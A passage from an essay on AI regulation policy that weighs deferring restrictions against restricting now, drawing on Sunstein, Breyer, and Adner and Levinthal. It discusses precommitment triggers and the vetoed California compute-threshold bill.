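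Deferring restrictions may also make them less likely to be adopted later. Sunstein describes a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about a law that requires officials to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Breyer reasoned that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have nearly finished, so a late study may change nothing. Companies that have reorganised their research around AI, and investors who have paid for the data centres, would give a government similar reasons to let the automation continue.

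*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies how companies adopt AI, draws on Adner and Levinthal for a stricter definition of a real option. The holder must have a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. Deferring a restriction meets this definition only if the government will have the legal power to act and can survive what happens in the meantime. Restricting now meets it only if the government can lift the restriction in practice and the losses until then are limited.

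Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set deadlines and criteria in advance. Sunstein calls the benefit of binding oneself like this "precommitment value". For AI, a legislature could pass a restriction today that takes effect automatically if models cross a measured threshold. In the illustration, if this raised the chance of acting on bad news from 80% to 95%, the size of catastrophe needed to justify restricting now would rise from 54 to 133, so deferral is easier to defend when it comes with a trigger.

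Rigid triggers can fail too. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, though the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. That would keep the trigger accurate, but companies could then argue for a higher threshold each time their models approached it.
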